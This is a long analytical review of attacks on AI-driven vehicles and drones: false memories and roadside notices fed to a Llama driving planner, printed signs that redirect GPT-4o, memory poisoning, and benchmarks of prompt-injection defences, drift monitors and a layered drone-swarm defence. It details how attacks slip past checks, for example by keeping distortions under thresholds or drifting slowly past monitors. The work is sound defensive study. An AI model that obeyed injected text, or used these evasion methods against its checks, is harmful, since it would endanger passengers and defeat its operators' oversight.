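On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance hit a mountain in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and official notices had warned pilots about it. The crew lost GPS soon after take-off. UKFSC's *Beech C90 CFIT Following Loss of GPS* (2026) describes how controllers told them that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude and gave them headings to fly. But the destination's weather equipment was out of service, which ruled out instrument approaches, according to AVweb's *NTSB*, an article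 on the investigators' preliminary report. The crew asked for a visual approach on a moonless night. The flight's defences included a warning, radar guidance and two pilots, but the failure of weather equipment unrelated to GPS removed one of the main alternatives to satellite navigation.

The investigators have not yet determined a cause. A US government safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin, 2026), states only that the jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation. Jamming near the test range can also protect aircraft. Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests there, explains in *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) that some tests use spoofing, and that the Army placed jammers along the perimeter to keep the false signals from misleading civil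 aircraft. Losing the satellite position is usually safer than receiving a false one, but only if the crew has another way to navigate.

How much any layer helps is much harder to determine, because nobody flew the same flight without it. Tens of thousands of flights met interference and landed, but most might have landed without the layer. Interference before an accident is also weak evidence that it caused the accident. In June 2025, the tanker *Front Eagle* appeared to be in Iran shortly before it collided with another tanker off the United Arab Emirates. Gulf News' *Ship collision off coast due to navigational misjudgment* (2025) reported that the UAE's energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgment by one of the vessels.

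Murphy's figures on receivers come closest to a comparison. Among Boeing 777s that suffered a false date or time, 85% with one receiver model recovered before landing, against 52% and 45% with two others. Murphy cautions that the models were exposed to different interference, so the gap may reflect where the airlines fly. Boeing is now updating both receivers and ground-proximity software. Airlines could compare the same aircraft types on the same routes before and after an update, but the interference would also have to stay roughly the same. In a flight simulator, an instructor can avoid that problem by repeating one spoofing attack exactly and removing one defence at a time.

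## False context given to a language model that plans driving

A car can detect a false satellite position by comparing it with readings from other instruments. A language model that plans driving also takes in text, such as the passenger's requests, records of earlier trips, messages from roadside transmitters and the wording of signs. False text can lead to a plan that is wrong but physically safe, and a check that looks only for physical danger will approve it.

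### Two agents and a fixed check

Eslami and Yu divide the planning between two AI agents. The personal agent talks to the passenger, keeps a long-term memory of preferences and can query outside services such as traffic servers. It describes what the passenger wants, such as arriving quickly, but does not propose manoeuvres. The driving-strategy agent combines that description with sensor summaries and radio messages, then proposes speeds, routes and lane changes. It cannot operate the steering or brakes, and every proposal goes to the fixed safety check.

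Because of this division, no single component can interpret a wish, plan a manoeuvre and authorise it, which limits the damage from a compromised agent. The division helps much less against false information, because the driving-strategy agent has to accept the passenger's wishes without verifying them, and the safety check covers only the manoeuvre.

### A false memory and a false speed limit

Eslami and Yu tried two attacks on this design, using Meta's language model Llama 3.1. In the first, they added one entry to the personal agent's memory saying that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal issues. They then ran eight driving scenarios, some urgent and some routine. In the second, they left the memory unchanged and sent the driving-strategy agent a false roadside notice that maintenance work had lowered the speed limit, for example from 80 to 40 km/h. They tested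 this on a highway, an arterial road, a ring road and a residential street.

| Attack | Target speed before | Target speed after |
|---|---|---|
| False memory, eight scenarios | 80–90 km/h | 30–60 km/h |
| False notice, worst high-speed case | About 90 km/h | 36 km/h |
| False notice, another high-speed case | 90 km/h | 54 km/h |
| False notice, residential street | 45 km/h | 9 km/h |

The safety check approved every plan.

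After the first attack, some speeds were well above the 45 km/h in the false memory and others were well below it, so the entry did not act as a speed limit. It apparently made the model's plans more cautious in general. A filter that searched the output for the planted number would have found no match.

A slow plan can still do harm. An urgent 20-kilometre trip takes 15 minutes at 80 km/h and half an hour at 40. On a road where everyone else drives at 90, a car doing 36 is 15 metres per second slower than the traffic, and a driver 75 metres behind has five seconds to react. It is unknown how often this would cause a crash, because the experiments ended once a target speed was chosen, and no real or simulated car drove at it. They also tested only one model, from 2024. They are good evidence that a single false sentence can get through this design, but they don't give a success rate for current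 models.

### Would a minimum speed or a map have helped?

A rule against driving too slowly would be at best a partial fix. A minimum of 60 km/h on fast roads would have rejected the speeds of 36 and 54 km/h, but not 9 km/h on a residential street, where no such minimum makes sense. The rule would also need exceptions for queues, fog, roadworks and mechanical faults, and both attacks worked by claiming such an exception.

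Rejecting a plan could also help the attacker slow the car. If the safety check substitutes a more cautious plan, that plan will normally be slower.

Comparing the notice with a stored map would work better, but it isn't enough on its own. If the map gives the limit as 80 and the notice gives it as 40, the notice may still be genuine, because maps often lack temporary roadworks. The car needs other evidence, such as cones and temporary signs detected by a camera or the speeds of other cars measured by radar, but it has neither on an empty road a kilometre before the supposed roadworks.

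The map cannot expose the false memory, because that memory concerns the car and not the road. Comparing it with the car's own diagnostic system could, since that system would have recorded no fault. In both cases, the useful check is to identify the reason for the low target speed and look for a second source that confirms it. Eslami and Yu recommend comparisons over time, between sensors and with maps, but they did not build any. A safety check that verified reasons would have to receive them along with the manoeuvres, and it would lose some of the simplicity that makes it predictable.

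### The claim about combining four checks

Eslami and Yu recommend that designers use the four checks introduced earlier, and write that the robustness these give together "cannot be achieved by any single mechanism alone". They argue for this by observing that attacks can span several system layers. They did not test the claim, since neither experiment included any of the four checks, and they leave the development of concrete defences to future work.

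Applied to the paper's own two attacks, the claim looks plausible:

| Check | False memory of a fault | False roadside speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Finds nothing, because driving slowly breaks no physical law | Finds nothing, for the same reason |
| Drift detection | Could catch a sudden fall in the car's usual speeds, but miss one spread over months | Could catch the fall, but would also react to real roadworks |
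| Provenance check | Rejects an entry from an unauthorised source, but not one saved during the owner's own session | Rejects an unsigned notice, but not one from a dishonest holder of a valid certificate |
| Cross-source validation | Finds no fault in the car's diagnostics | Finds a conflict with the map, which the camera or nearby traffic may settle |

No check in the table deals reliably with both attacks, and the provenance and cross-source checks cover some of each other's gaps. But this only supports a weak version of the claim. A car that raises an alarm whenever any of its four checks does will always detect at least as many attacks as its best check would alone, but it will also raise every false alarm that any of them raises. If each check raised one false alarm in every thousand trips, the car could raise up to four in that many trips.

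The stronger claim, that combining the four checks makes the car safer overall, needs an experiment. A researcher would have to run the same attacks against each check alone and against all four together, hold the false-alarm rate constant, and let the attacker adapt. The table also shows that the four checks don't contribute equally, since invariants, which work well for drones, contribute almost nothing when the falsehood is about a reason for driving slowly.

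### Signs that a model obeys

If a planner can read text in camera images, an attacker can give it false context without access to the car's memory or radio. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed printed text in view of cameras that supplied images to vision-language models, which process both images and text. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its input as an instruction. The team presented the work at a 2026 IEEE conference on secure machine learning, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*.

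In the three main tasks, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another drone had to pick out a police car, and a driving system had to choose its next action from photographs of real streets. The team also tested a small robot car in a corridor where a second vehicle blocked its way, so the right decision was to stop. The models tested were GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL, a smaller open-weight model. The figures below are the percentages of cases in which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the three main tasks, they come from images the team had not used when designing the signs.

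| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a landing roof | 0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
| Identifying a police car | 0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Choosing a driving action | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

Even without a sign, InternVL chose the attacker's driving action a third of the time, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was much more reliable without a sign but much easier to redirect with one, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading of text. In a flight simulation of the landing task, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but chose the roof covered in debris in 92% of runs when there was one.

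In the robot car's explanations, GPT-4o noted the obstacle and the danger of a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of failure, in which the system reads the text correctly but wrongly treats it as a command. Comparing sensors would not help, because the sign is really there and a second camera would show it too.

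A fixed safety check would work better in this corridor than it did against the slow plans, because a distance sensor and a rule against driving into obstacles would probably have stopped the robot regardless of the model's output. However, the same rule could not detect that a drone was following the wrong car.

Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences without testing them: filters that look for text in the image or injected commands in the output, training that makes models resist such text, and methods with mathematical guarantees against altered patches of an image. They doubt two simpler ideas. Accepting instructions only from authenticated people can work in a household, but a road worker holding up a handwritten sign has no credentials that the car can check. Removing all text from the images would prevent the car from obeying that worker. They conclude that the machine has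 to judge whether an instruction suits its physical situation and mission. That is probably right, but unless another component makes this judgement, it falls to the same sort of model that the attacker's sign misled.

### Why false memories are hard to find

A sign affects a car only while the camera can see it, whereas a false memory can affect every later trip. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated unsafe behaviour among the dangers of memory poisoning for this reason. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, tracks whether the false content enters the memory, whether the agent later retrieves it, how long the original entry survives and whether the agent writes new entries containing the false content. In a car, the agent might retrieve the false 45 km/h entry, drive slowly for a week and then save a note that the owner likes to drive slowly.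 Deleting the original entry would then not solve the problem, because the note would remain.

A tester can find the entry that changes the agent's behaviour by neutralising one entry at a time and replaying the task. In the speed attack, the target speed would return to about 80 km/h only when the false entry was neutralised. Reading the entries is a poor way to find the harmful one because it can look routine. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves five memories before booking a flight. One that looks suspicious is harmless, while a routine-looking one causes the agent to send the payment details to an attacker.

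Testing five memories takes five replays, which is too slow for a moving car. DriftGuard therefore runs the replays in advance and uses the results to train a smaller model, which estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts. The approach is sensible, but testing one memory at a time can miss a falsehood that the agent has already copied into a second entry, because neutralising either entry alone may change nothing.

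Monitoring an agent's use of its memory is not enough either. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examined a detector that looks for sequences of operations, such as reading a memory and then sending an email. An agent that leaks data performs the same operations as one that reminds its team of a deadline. They differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignores by design. In 4,360 harmless sessions, the false-alarm rate depended on the particular model's usual behaviour. A car that reads a memory and then sets a speed would present the same difficulty.

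Few researchers have worked on defending against false context. Liu and colleagues collected 61 studies of defences for robots and vehicles that use large AI models, and found that they focused on the final actions and gave less attention to memory. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found no earlier work that defended against poisoning through untrusted tool inputs and also measured how much the defence reduced usefulness.

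### Keeping untrusted text from giving orders

Several defences are meant to limit the consequences when the model treats false information as true. The false roadside notice shows how they would work together.

The car's software would first label every piece of content with its origin, such as the passenger, the diagnostic system, a certified roadside unit or text captured by the camera. The label has to stay attached when the model summarises the content or saves it to memory. Otherwise the model could retrieve a claim from a web page a week later and treat it as established fact.

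The planner would then fix the structure of its plan using only trusted input, before it reads anything else. For a trip to hospital, the plan might be to take the fastest route at the highest legal speed that conditions allow. Text that arrives later can fill blanks in this plan but cannot add steps, so the text on a road sign cannot add a left turn. CaMeL, a defence for office-type agents, works roughly this way. It would not stop the false notice, however, because the current speed limit is a legitimate blank and the notice fills it with a false value.

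For such values the software needs a list of authorised sources. It could accept a speed cap for a mechanical fault only from the diagnostic system, and a temporary speed limit only from a signed notice that the camera later confirms. The false memory would fail this test however convincing its wording. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) applies a similar principle to memory. New entries go into an untrusted store, and only the software around the model can move them to the trusted store, as structured entries with little authority. The paper acknowledges that this makes memory less expressive. For example, a request to drive gently when a passenger feels sick doesn't fit into a field as neatly as a preferred cabin temperature does.

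Finally, something outside the model has to enforce these rules. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies three long-standing criteria for a security monitor: nothing can bypass it, nothing can tamper with it, and people can verify that it works. Rules written in the model's prompt meet none of them. Eslami and Yu's safety check is in the right place by this standard, since it sits outside both agents and every plan must pass through it. It failed because it had no rules about where a speed limit came from.

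### What protection costs in usefulness

*Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a dozen defences and variants on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents handle emails, web pages and documents. These are office tasks, but as in driving, an agent sometimes has to follow instructions from outside to do its job properly. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

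| Defence | Successful attacks, of 560 | Tasks completed without attack, of 60 | Tasks completed under attack, of 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 282 | 27 | 202 |
| Marking untrusted text (Spotlighting) | 263 | 25 | 211 |
| Repeating the user's request | 177 | 25 | 211 |
| AgentWatcher | 0 | 23 | 53 |
| ROPE | 24 | 18 | 166 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 17 | 28 | 219 |

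Marking untrusted text hardly helped, presumably because the defence still depends on the model treating marked text as untrusted. CaMeL, which fixes its plan in advance, stopped every attack but completed no tasks. This suggests that such plans work poorly when the task depends on instructions that arrive later. A car that used one could be unable to follow a road worker's directions.

AgentWatcher's results look much better except in the last column. It stopped every attack and still completed 23 of the 60 ordinary tasks, but it completed only 9% of tasks under attack. An attacker who only wants to stop the work can therefore still succeed, as with the spoofing detectors that leave a vehicle without a position.

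Wang and colleagues' own method uses GPT-5 to repeatedly rewrite the software around the agent, building only on versions that remain useful. The resulting software has the best balance in the table, but the team developed and selected it on this benchmark. More convincingly, the same software, unchanged, reduced successful attacks from 180 to 5 on a different model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. By contrast, Progent, which restricts an agent's permissions, cut successful attacks from 282 to 66 on GPT-4o-mini, but on the Qwen model they rose from 180 to 510.

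The team also searched for new attacks adapted to its defended agents. Of the 82 that succeeded without spoiling the user's task, 43 also worked against all four software versions on which the team replayed them. The scores in the table do not include these attacks.

### How long drift detection takes

A poisoned agent may change gradually, without ever taking a forbidden action. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) measured how long a drift detector takes to detect such a change. The detector records an agent's normal behaviour over 50 steps and never updates that record. It then computes a score from changes in the mix of tools the agent uses, the average risk of those tools and how far the agent passes work to other agents. A separate rule check flags forbidden tools and excessive delegation. In every test, the agent's behaviour began to shift at step 50, and the rule check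 flagged nothing.

| Test | Alarm threshold | Steps from onset to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, work passed on through more agents | 0.20 | 80 |
| Simulation, two shifts towards riskier tools | 0.20 | 206 and 208 |
| Agent software with a stand-in for the language model, six runs | 0.20 | 126 on average |
| Workflow software | 0.30 | 9 |

The paper's abstract gives the longest delay as 258 steps, but that figure is measured from the start of the run, not the onset. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the delays grew to between 286 and 752 steps, probably because the same change was spread over a longer period.

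If a driving agent made one decision every five seconds, 126 steps would take more than ten minutes. That might be acceptable for detecting a slow change in the car's habits, but it is far too late for a false speed limit. The detector could also miss the speed attacks, because the agent would use the same tools and only the target speed would change. The margin for error also looks thin, since in one simulation the score was 0.154 during the normal period and reached only 0.217 at the end, with the alarm threshold at 0.20. No live language model chose the actions in the simulations or the six runs, so the variability of a real one could make false alarms more common.

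A detection delay is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) reports both for a narrower problem, detecting when a language model starts to invent facts. Among the cases it caught, a cumulative-sum detector raised the alarm 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words) after the onset, compared with 31 for a simpler method at the same false-alarm rate. Nobody has yet published a comparable figure for an agent that plans driving.

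Fernandez's detector keeps its record of normal behaviour frozen so that an attacker cannot gradually shift it. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five language-model agents that exchanged answers and stored them in memory. A monitor with a fixed baseline, like Fernandez's, kept raising false alarms as the agents learned. A monitor that compared each step with the previous 200 avoided most of these alarms and caught an agent that turned hostile over 10 steps. When the agent turned hostile over 800 steps, the baseline moved with it and the monitor largely missed the change, and the other agents' accuracy settled at a lower level than after the 10-step attack.

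The learning detector on the rover had the same weakness, but the problem is harder to avoid in a personal agent because it has to learn the owner's habits. The record can look the same whether the owner has started to prefer slower journeys or an attacker has planted that preference. The car could ask the owner before acting on a large change, but it could not ask often because, according to Eslami and Yu, people who receive too many requests for confirmation start to give rushed and inconsistent answers.

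## A drone swarm defended by five layers

Eslami and Yu recommended four kinds of check for vehicles with AI agents but did not build any of them. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) built and measured five defence layers for a simulated drone swarm that a language model schedules. The layers include all four kinds of check. The most useful result is that two layers that detected every attack left the swarm worse off than it was with no defence.

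### Three drones and twenty sensors

Three drones fly fixed routes 100 metres above a square field, 100 metres on each side, and collect data by radio from twenty sensors on the ground. Every five seconds the language model assigns each drone to one sensor. A mission lasts thirty of these time slots, or two and a half minutes. In each slot a sensor gathers 2.6 packets on average and never more than 4. It can store 60, and a drone collects up to 24 in a successful visit.

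Scheduling matters because a sensor left unvisited for too long fills up and loses any new data. In the simulation, a sensor that starts with 21 packets is full after about 15 slots. A visit also fails if the radio link is poor. *LLM-Enabled In-Context Learning for Data Collection Scheduling in UAV-assisted Sensor Networks* (Emami, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already used a language model to schedule data collection by a single drone. The model's schedule lost about 56% fewer packets than a rule that always chose the strongest link, but a misleading example in the task description could make the model favour sensors with bad links.

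For each sensor, the swarm's model receives the packet backlog, the remaining battery energy and the path loss, which is how much the signal weakens on its way to the drone, in decibels. *LLM-Centric Agentic AI for UAV Swarms* (Emami, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that falsifies these numbers to make some sensors look urgent and others look as if they can wait. At its standard strength of 3, the attack makes a sensor look urgent by tripling its reported backlog and dividing its reported energy and path loss by three. It does the reverse to make a sensor look as if it can wait. The false report contains only numbers, so a filter for prompt injection would not detect it.

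Homaei and colleagues measure harm as the number of packets lost to overflow plus the number of failed transmissions. Normal missions without defences averaged 39.9. These missions had 90 assignments each, of which 58.5% succeeded, so roughly 37 of the 39.9 would be failed transmissions and very little would be overflow.

### Authentication and physical limits

The first layer is an integrity gate with two tests. The software that writes each report attaches a tag:

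tag = MAC(key; report, slot number, counter)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short number that nobody can compute without the secret key. The receiving software recomputes the MAC and accepts the report only if the two values match and the report's counter has gone up. The counter stops an attacker from replaying an old, genuine report.

The other test rejects physically impossible values. Backlog has to lie between 0 and 60 packets, and energy between 0 and 50 joules. For path loss, the lower limit is the loss to a drone directly overhead with a clear view:

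minimum loss = 20 log₁₀(4πH / λ) + clear-view loss

Here *H* is the drone's height and *λ* is the radio wavelength. The upper limit assumes a sensor in the far corner of the field and an obstructed view. The limits are 73.4 and 97.2 decibels. The team widened them slightly because noise would otherwise have caused the gate to reject 23% of genuine path-loss readings.

In such a small field, real losses are close to the lower limit, so an attacker can reduce a reported loss by only about 2% before it falls below that limit. But backlog and energy can be zero, so an attacker can still make a sensor with a full backlog appear to have none, or a charged sensor appear to have no energy.

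### Comparison with geometry and service history

If an attacker takes over the software that writes the reports, the tags will still be valid. The second layer, a cross-check, compares two of the three numbers in each report with predictions made from other data. It calculates the expected path losses from the drones' planned positions and the sensors' fixed coordinates, and it rejects the report if any reported loss differs from its expected value by more than 1.88 decibels. This limit is well above the noise's standard deviation of 0.5 decibels because the check tests twenty readings at once and must raise a false alarm in at most 1% of slots. By the team's formula, the check should catch any attacker who scales the losses by a factor of at least 73.4 / (73.4 − 1.88) = 1.026, an increase of 2.6%.

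The team calculated that boundary before running any attacks. In tests where the attack began mid-mission, the check caught 10% of attacks with a 1% distortion, 77% with a 2% distortion, and all of them at the predicted boundary. A designer can therefore work out in advance how large a distortion can get past the check.

The energy prediction uses the sensor's last reported energy and the work it has done since:

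expected energy = last reported energy − 0.35 × packets sent − 0.05

A sensor that reported 40 joules and then sent 24 packets should now report about 31.55 joules. An attacker could shift each reading by less than the noise allowance, so the layer also adds up the changes over five slots, much as a cumulative-sum test does with small residuals.

### The queue check

Backlog has no such prediction, because only the sensor knows how many packets it has gathered. The drones do know how many they have collected, however. The third layer uses that number to work out how many packets must have arrived between two reports:

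implied arrivals = new backlog − max(0, old backlog − packets served)

The answer has to lie between 0 and 4. Suppose a sensor holds 30 packets, a drone collects 24 and another 4 arrive. The next honest report is 10, and the implied arrivals are 10 − 6 = 4. If an attacker triples both reports, they become 90 and 30, and the implied arrivals are 30 − 66 = −36. For an attacker who multiplies the backlog by *k*, the general formula is:

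implied arrivals = k × true arrivals − (k − 1) × packets served

With the same numbers, this gives 3 × 4 − 2 × 24 = −36. No sensor can gather a negative number of packets, so the report must be false.

In practice the integrity gate would already have rejected a backlog of 90, since the sensor can store only 60. The queue check is needed for smaller exaggerations. If the attacker multiplies by 1.5, the reports are 45 and 15. Both are possible, but together they imply −6 arrivals, which is impossible. The largest factor that can pass just after a visit is 24 / (24 − 4) = 1.2, which makes the implied arrivals exactly zero.

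The check can catch even smaller exaggerations when no drone has visited the sensor, because the implied arrivals are then *k* times the true ones. A factor of 1.05 turns 4 arrivals into 4.2, which exceeds the maximum of 4. With that factor, the check rejected about 59% of slots. But this depends on knowing the maximum exactly. If an operator set it at 5 to be safe, an attacker could inflate an unvisited sensor's backlog by 25% from the start of the mission without setting off the check.

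Checks based on conservation laws usually get weaker as an attacker controls more of the sources. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) applied one to pedestrian counters in Melbourne, where people who walk into a junction must walk out unless they enter a building or catch a tram. Against an attacker who knew the whole system and optimised the false counts, the check reduced the worst distortion by 54% when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19% when they controlled a third of the counters. The swarm's attacker controls all twenty reports, but the queue check still works because the number of packets served comes from the drones' own delivery receipts, which bypass the compromised software.

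### Schedule repair and fallback

The fourth layer, schedule repair, checks the model's proposed assignments instead of the reports. No two sensors may together receive more than 15 of the 36 drone visits in any 12 slots, and no sensor may wait more than 18 slots for a visit. When a proposal breaks either rule, the layer reassigns a drone to the reachable sensor that has waited longest. It uses the swarm's own record of visits, so false reports cannot steer the repair.

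Only the waiting rule took effect. The attack moved visits from some sensors to others without concentrating them much. In calibration runs, the two busiest sensors took at most 13 of 36 visits in normal operation and 14 under attack. The longest wait rose from 18 slots to 30, so at least one sensor went the whole mission without a visit. The rule acts a little late, because a sensor that starts with 21 packets will have lost about 8 by the time it has waited 18 slots. A limit of 14 slots would act in time, but in normal operation it would have forced repairs in 5.8% of slots.

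The fifth layer keeps an audit log and controls the fallback. Each log entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the new record and the previous hash:

new hash = H(previous hash, new record)

Anyone who later alters one entry therefore invalidates every hash after it. The log helps investigators but does nothing for the mission in progress.

The fallback takes over when the other layers have objected in at least four of the last five slots. It is a fixed rule without a language model, and it sends the drones to the reachable sensors with the highest scores:

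score = slots since last visit × backlog in the last accepted report

A sensor that has waited 10 slots with a backlog of 20 scores 200, so it comes ahead of one that has waited 4 slots with a backlog of 45. The language model regains control after three consecutive slots without an objection.

### A ladder of attackers

Homaei and colleagues tested the layers by giving each new attacker the means to defeat the previous layer. A common alternative, removing one layer at a time while repeating the same attack, would have been misleading here. If the attacker has no key, authentication blocks every false report, and the layers behind it appear to contribute nothing.

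| Attacker | Access and method | Layer meant to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | Alters reports in transit, without the key | Integrity gate |
| Key-holder | Controls the software that writes and signs reports, and knows the physical limits | Cross-check |
| Backlog-only attacker | Also knows the cross-check, so changes only the backlog | Queue check |
| Adaptive attacker | Knows the first four layers and keeps every change within their limits | Schedule repair and fallback, which can only limit the damage |

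The adaptive attacker came in two versions. The simpler one estimated which false report would do the most damage. The other ran a copy of the swarm's model, which anyone can download, tried eight candidate reports in every slot and chose the most harmful. This took 6,960 model runs and 8.4 hours on a graphics processor over thirty missions, which a hobbyist could easily manage.

The ladder is a good method for a system with a clear order of layers. But the designers of the defence also decide what each attacker may do, so the ladder cannot reveal an attack route they have not considered. The team partly addressed this weakness by adding an attacker who planted a false record in the model's memory instead of tampering with the live reports.

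### What each combination achieved

The team simulated thirty missions for each combination, using the same random arrivals and radio conditions each time, and set the thresholds on separate missions. A harm of 1 means the same losses as in normal operation without defences. "Attacker's schedule" is the share of slots in which all three drones went exactly where the attacker intended.

| Attacker | Active layers | Harm | Attacker's schedule | Fallback in charge |
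|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | None | 3.13 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Interceptor | Integrity gate | 5.61 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Interceptor | Integrity gate, fallback | 2.24 | 0.2% | 93.3% |
| Interceptor | Schedule repair | 2.33 | 6.9% | 0% |
| Interceptor | Integrity gate, schedule repair | 4.14 | 0% | 0% |
| Key-holder | Integrity gate | 3.16 | 7.0% | 0% |
| Key-holder | Integrity gate, cross-check | 5.51 | 0.2% | 0% |
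| Key-holder | All five | 2.24 | 0.2% | 93.6% |
| Backlog-only attacker | Integrity gate, cross-check | 0.97 | 0.1% | 0% |
| Backlog-only attacker | All five | 1.02 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Adaptive attacker with a copy of the model | All five | 1.08 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| None | All five | 1.03 | – | 0.3% |

### Why detection alone raised the harm

The integrity gate rejected every report that the interceptor altered, and the attacker's control of the schedule fell almost to zero, but losses were 79% higher than in the undefended swarm. The same thing happened when the cross-check caught the key-holder.

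The cause was that whenever the system rejected a report, it reused the last one it had accepted to keep the swarm working. The attack began almost at the start of the mission and never stopped, so the model kept receiving a description of the field as it was in the first moments. Suppose one sensor had 40 packets at the start and another had 20. Fifteen slots later, drones may have emptied the first, while the second has reached 59 and is about to overflow, but the old report still shows 40 and 20.

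The altered reports were evidently a better guide than the old ones, because the attack left some sensors' numbers unchanged and multiplied the others, so even a tripled backlog still fell after a visit and grew between visits. By rejecting the whole report, the gate removed the false priorities along with all the current information.

Old reports also distort the detection rate. The cross-check rejected every report from the key-holder, but the team attributes only about one in fifteen of these rejections to the manipulation in that slot. The rest followed from earlier rejections, because the system was comparing new reports with a reference it had stopped updating.

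The fallback also uses old backlogs, but it performs much better because its score multiplies the backlog by the time since the last visit, which comes from the swarm's own records and is always current. A neglected sensor therefore moves up the list however outdated its reported backlog is. Schedule repair works for the same reason. It detects no false reports and leaves the attacker's control of the schedule unchanged, but it removed 37.5% of the extra losses, compared with about 42% for the integrity gate and fallback together.

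### Better ways to respond

Homaei and colleagues tested only one rule for replacing a rejected report, and they limit their finding to that rule. They suggest calculating the missing path loss from the drones' positions, since an old value can be wrong by up to 3.1 decibels. It also seems possible to estimate the backlog by taking the last accepted value, adding 2.6 packets for each slot since then and subtracting the packets the drones have collected. In the example above, this would give a backlog of exactly 59 for the second sensor. Nobody has tested either estimate in this swarm.

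Discarding only the false data helps most when much of the data is still correct. In simulated missions with one type of sensor under attack, Dash and colleagues found that DeLorean completed every mission, while the method that ignores all the sensors completed 90%. When all five types were under attack, DeLorean also had to ignore all the sensors, and both methods completed 82%.

The "software sensors" designed by Choi, Kate and colleagues did much worse in the same tests than in the designers' own tests. Vehicles using them completed 64% of missions when one type of sensor was under attack, and every vehicle crashed when three or more types were.

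Handing control to a fallback can also be more drastic than necessary. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) makes this criticism of designs that switch to a separate, cautious controller after an alarm. Its method estimates how likely each sensor is to be compromised, probes further when the estimate is uncertain, and disables only the sensors that are likely to be compromised. This would work well against the key-holder's attack, in which some of the numbers are still true. It would help less against the interceptor, because a wrong tag does not show which numbers are false.

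### What the score of 1.08 measures

The table's results of 3.13 with no defence and 1.08 with all five layers come from different attackers, so the difference between them does not show how much the layers helped. The interceptor, which produced the first result, multiplied and divided path loss by three, while the adaptive attacker, which produced the second, could change it by only about 2%. The team did not run the adaptive attacker against an undefended swarm, so the 1.08 has no baseline.

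The layers are partly responsible for the low score, because their limits force an attacker who wants to stay hidden to keep the attack mild. But an attacker with the same key who only wants the mission to fail can send grossly false reports, and the harm is then 2.24 even with all five layers. That is the full defence's worst result among the attacks in the study, and operators should plan around it.

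It is also hard to credit the gain to all five layers. Against the key-holder, the integrity gate, cross-check and fallback alone produced the same losses in every mission as the full set. Against the backlog-only attacker, the first two layers alone scored 0.97 and all five scored 1.02. To avoid the queue check, this attacker exaggerated favoured backlogs by only about half a percent on average, and it did no measurable damage. The team accepts that this result confirms the calculated limits but does not independently test them. The queue check's mathematics is sound, but the experiment does not show that the check saved any packets.

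Two missions were also much worse than the average of 1.08 suggests. Copying the swarm's model made no significant difference overall, and in 14 of the 30 missions it did less damage than the simpler method. In two others it added 47 and 57 packets to the losses, more than a normal mission loses in total. Schedule repair never activated, because no sensor waited too long. Drones were probably visiting nearly empty sensors while full ones overflowed, which the waiting rule allows as long as every sensor eventually gets a visit.

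The false memory record gave the attacker exact control of the schedule in 1.6% of slots, the most of any attack on the full defence. No layer identified the record, but losses did not rise (0.95). Schedule repair may have prevented damage, or the record may have caused none even without repair.

### The cost of running five layers

Without an attack, the five layers added 1.07 packets to the average mission's losses, or 2.7%. Schedule repair caused 0.64 of those packets by overriding reasonable assignments. The checks together took 0.13 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible in a five-second slot. In a separate timing test with 1,000 sensors and 50 drones, the first four layers took about 3 milliseconds.

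Persistent attacks did much more harm, because the fallback was in charge about 93% of the time. An attacker without the key, who can only alter messages in transit, can therefore take the language model out of service for nearly the whole mission. When the key-holder's attack began a third of the way through, the fallback ran for 57% of the slots and the harm was 1.48, so the harm depends heavily on how quickly someone ends the attack.

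The team never ran the fallback through a full mission with honest reports, so it is unclear how much losing the language model matters. In a separate test, a simple reference scheduler with no language model lost 34.4 packets in normal operation, compared with 39.9 for the model, so the model may not be worth using for this task. Under an undefended attack, however, the reference scheduler lost about 474 packets and the model lost only 125, apparently because the model followed the reported priorities less strictly.

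That difference probably also explains why Emami and colleagues' 2026 study of the swarm architecture reported a harm of 14.2 for an attack that scored 3.13 here. The reference scheduler scored 13.8.

### Limits of the simulation

Nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication as of early December 2026, so the only evidence is one simulation of one small field.

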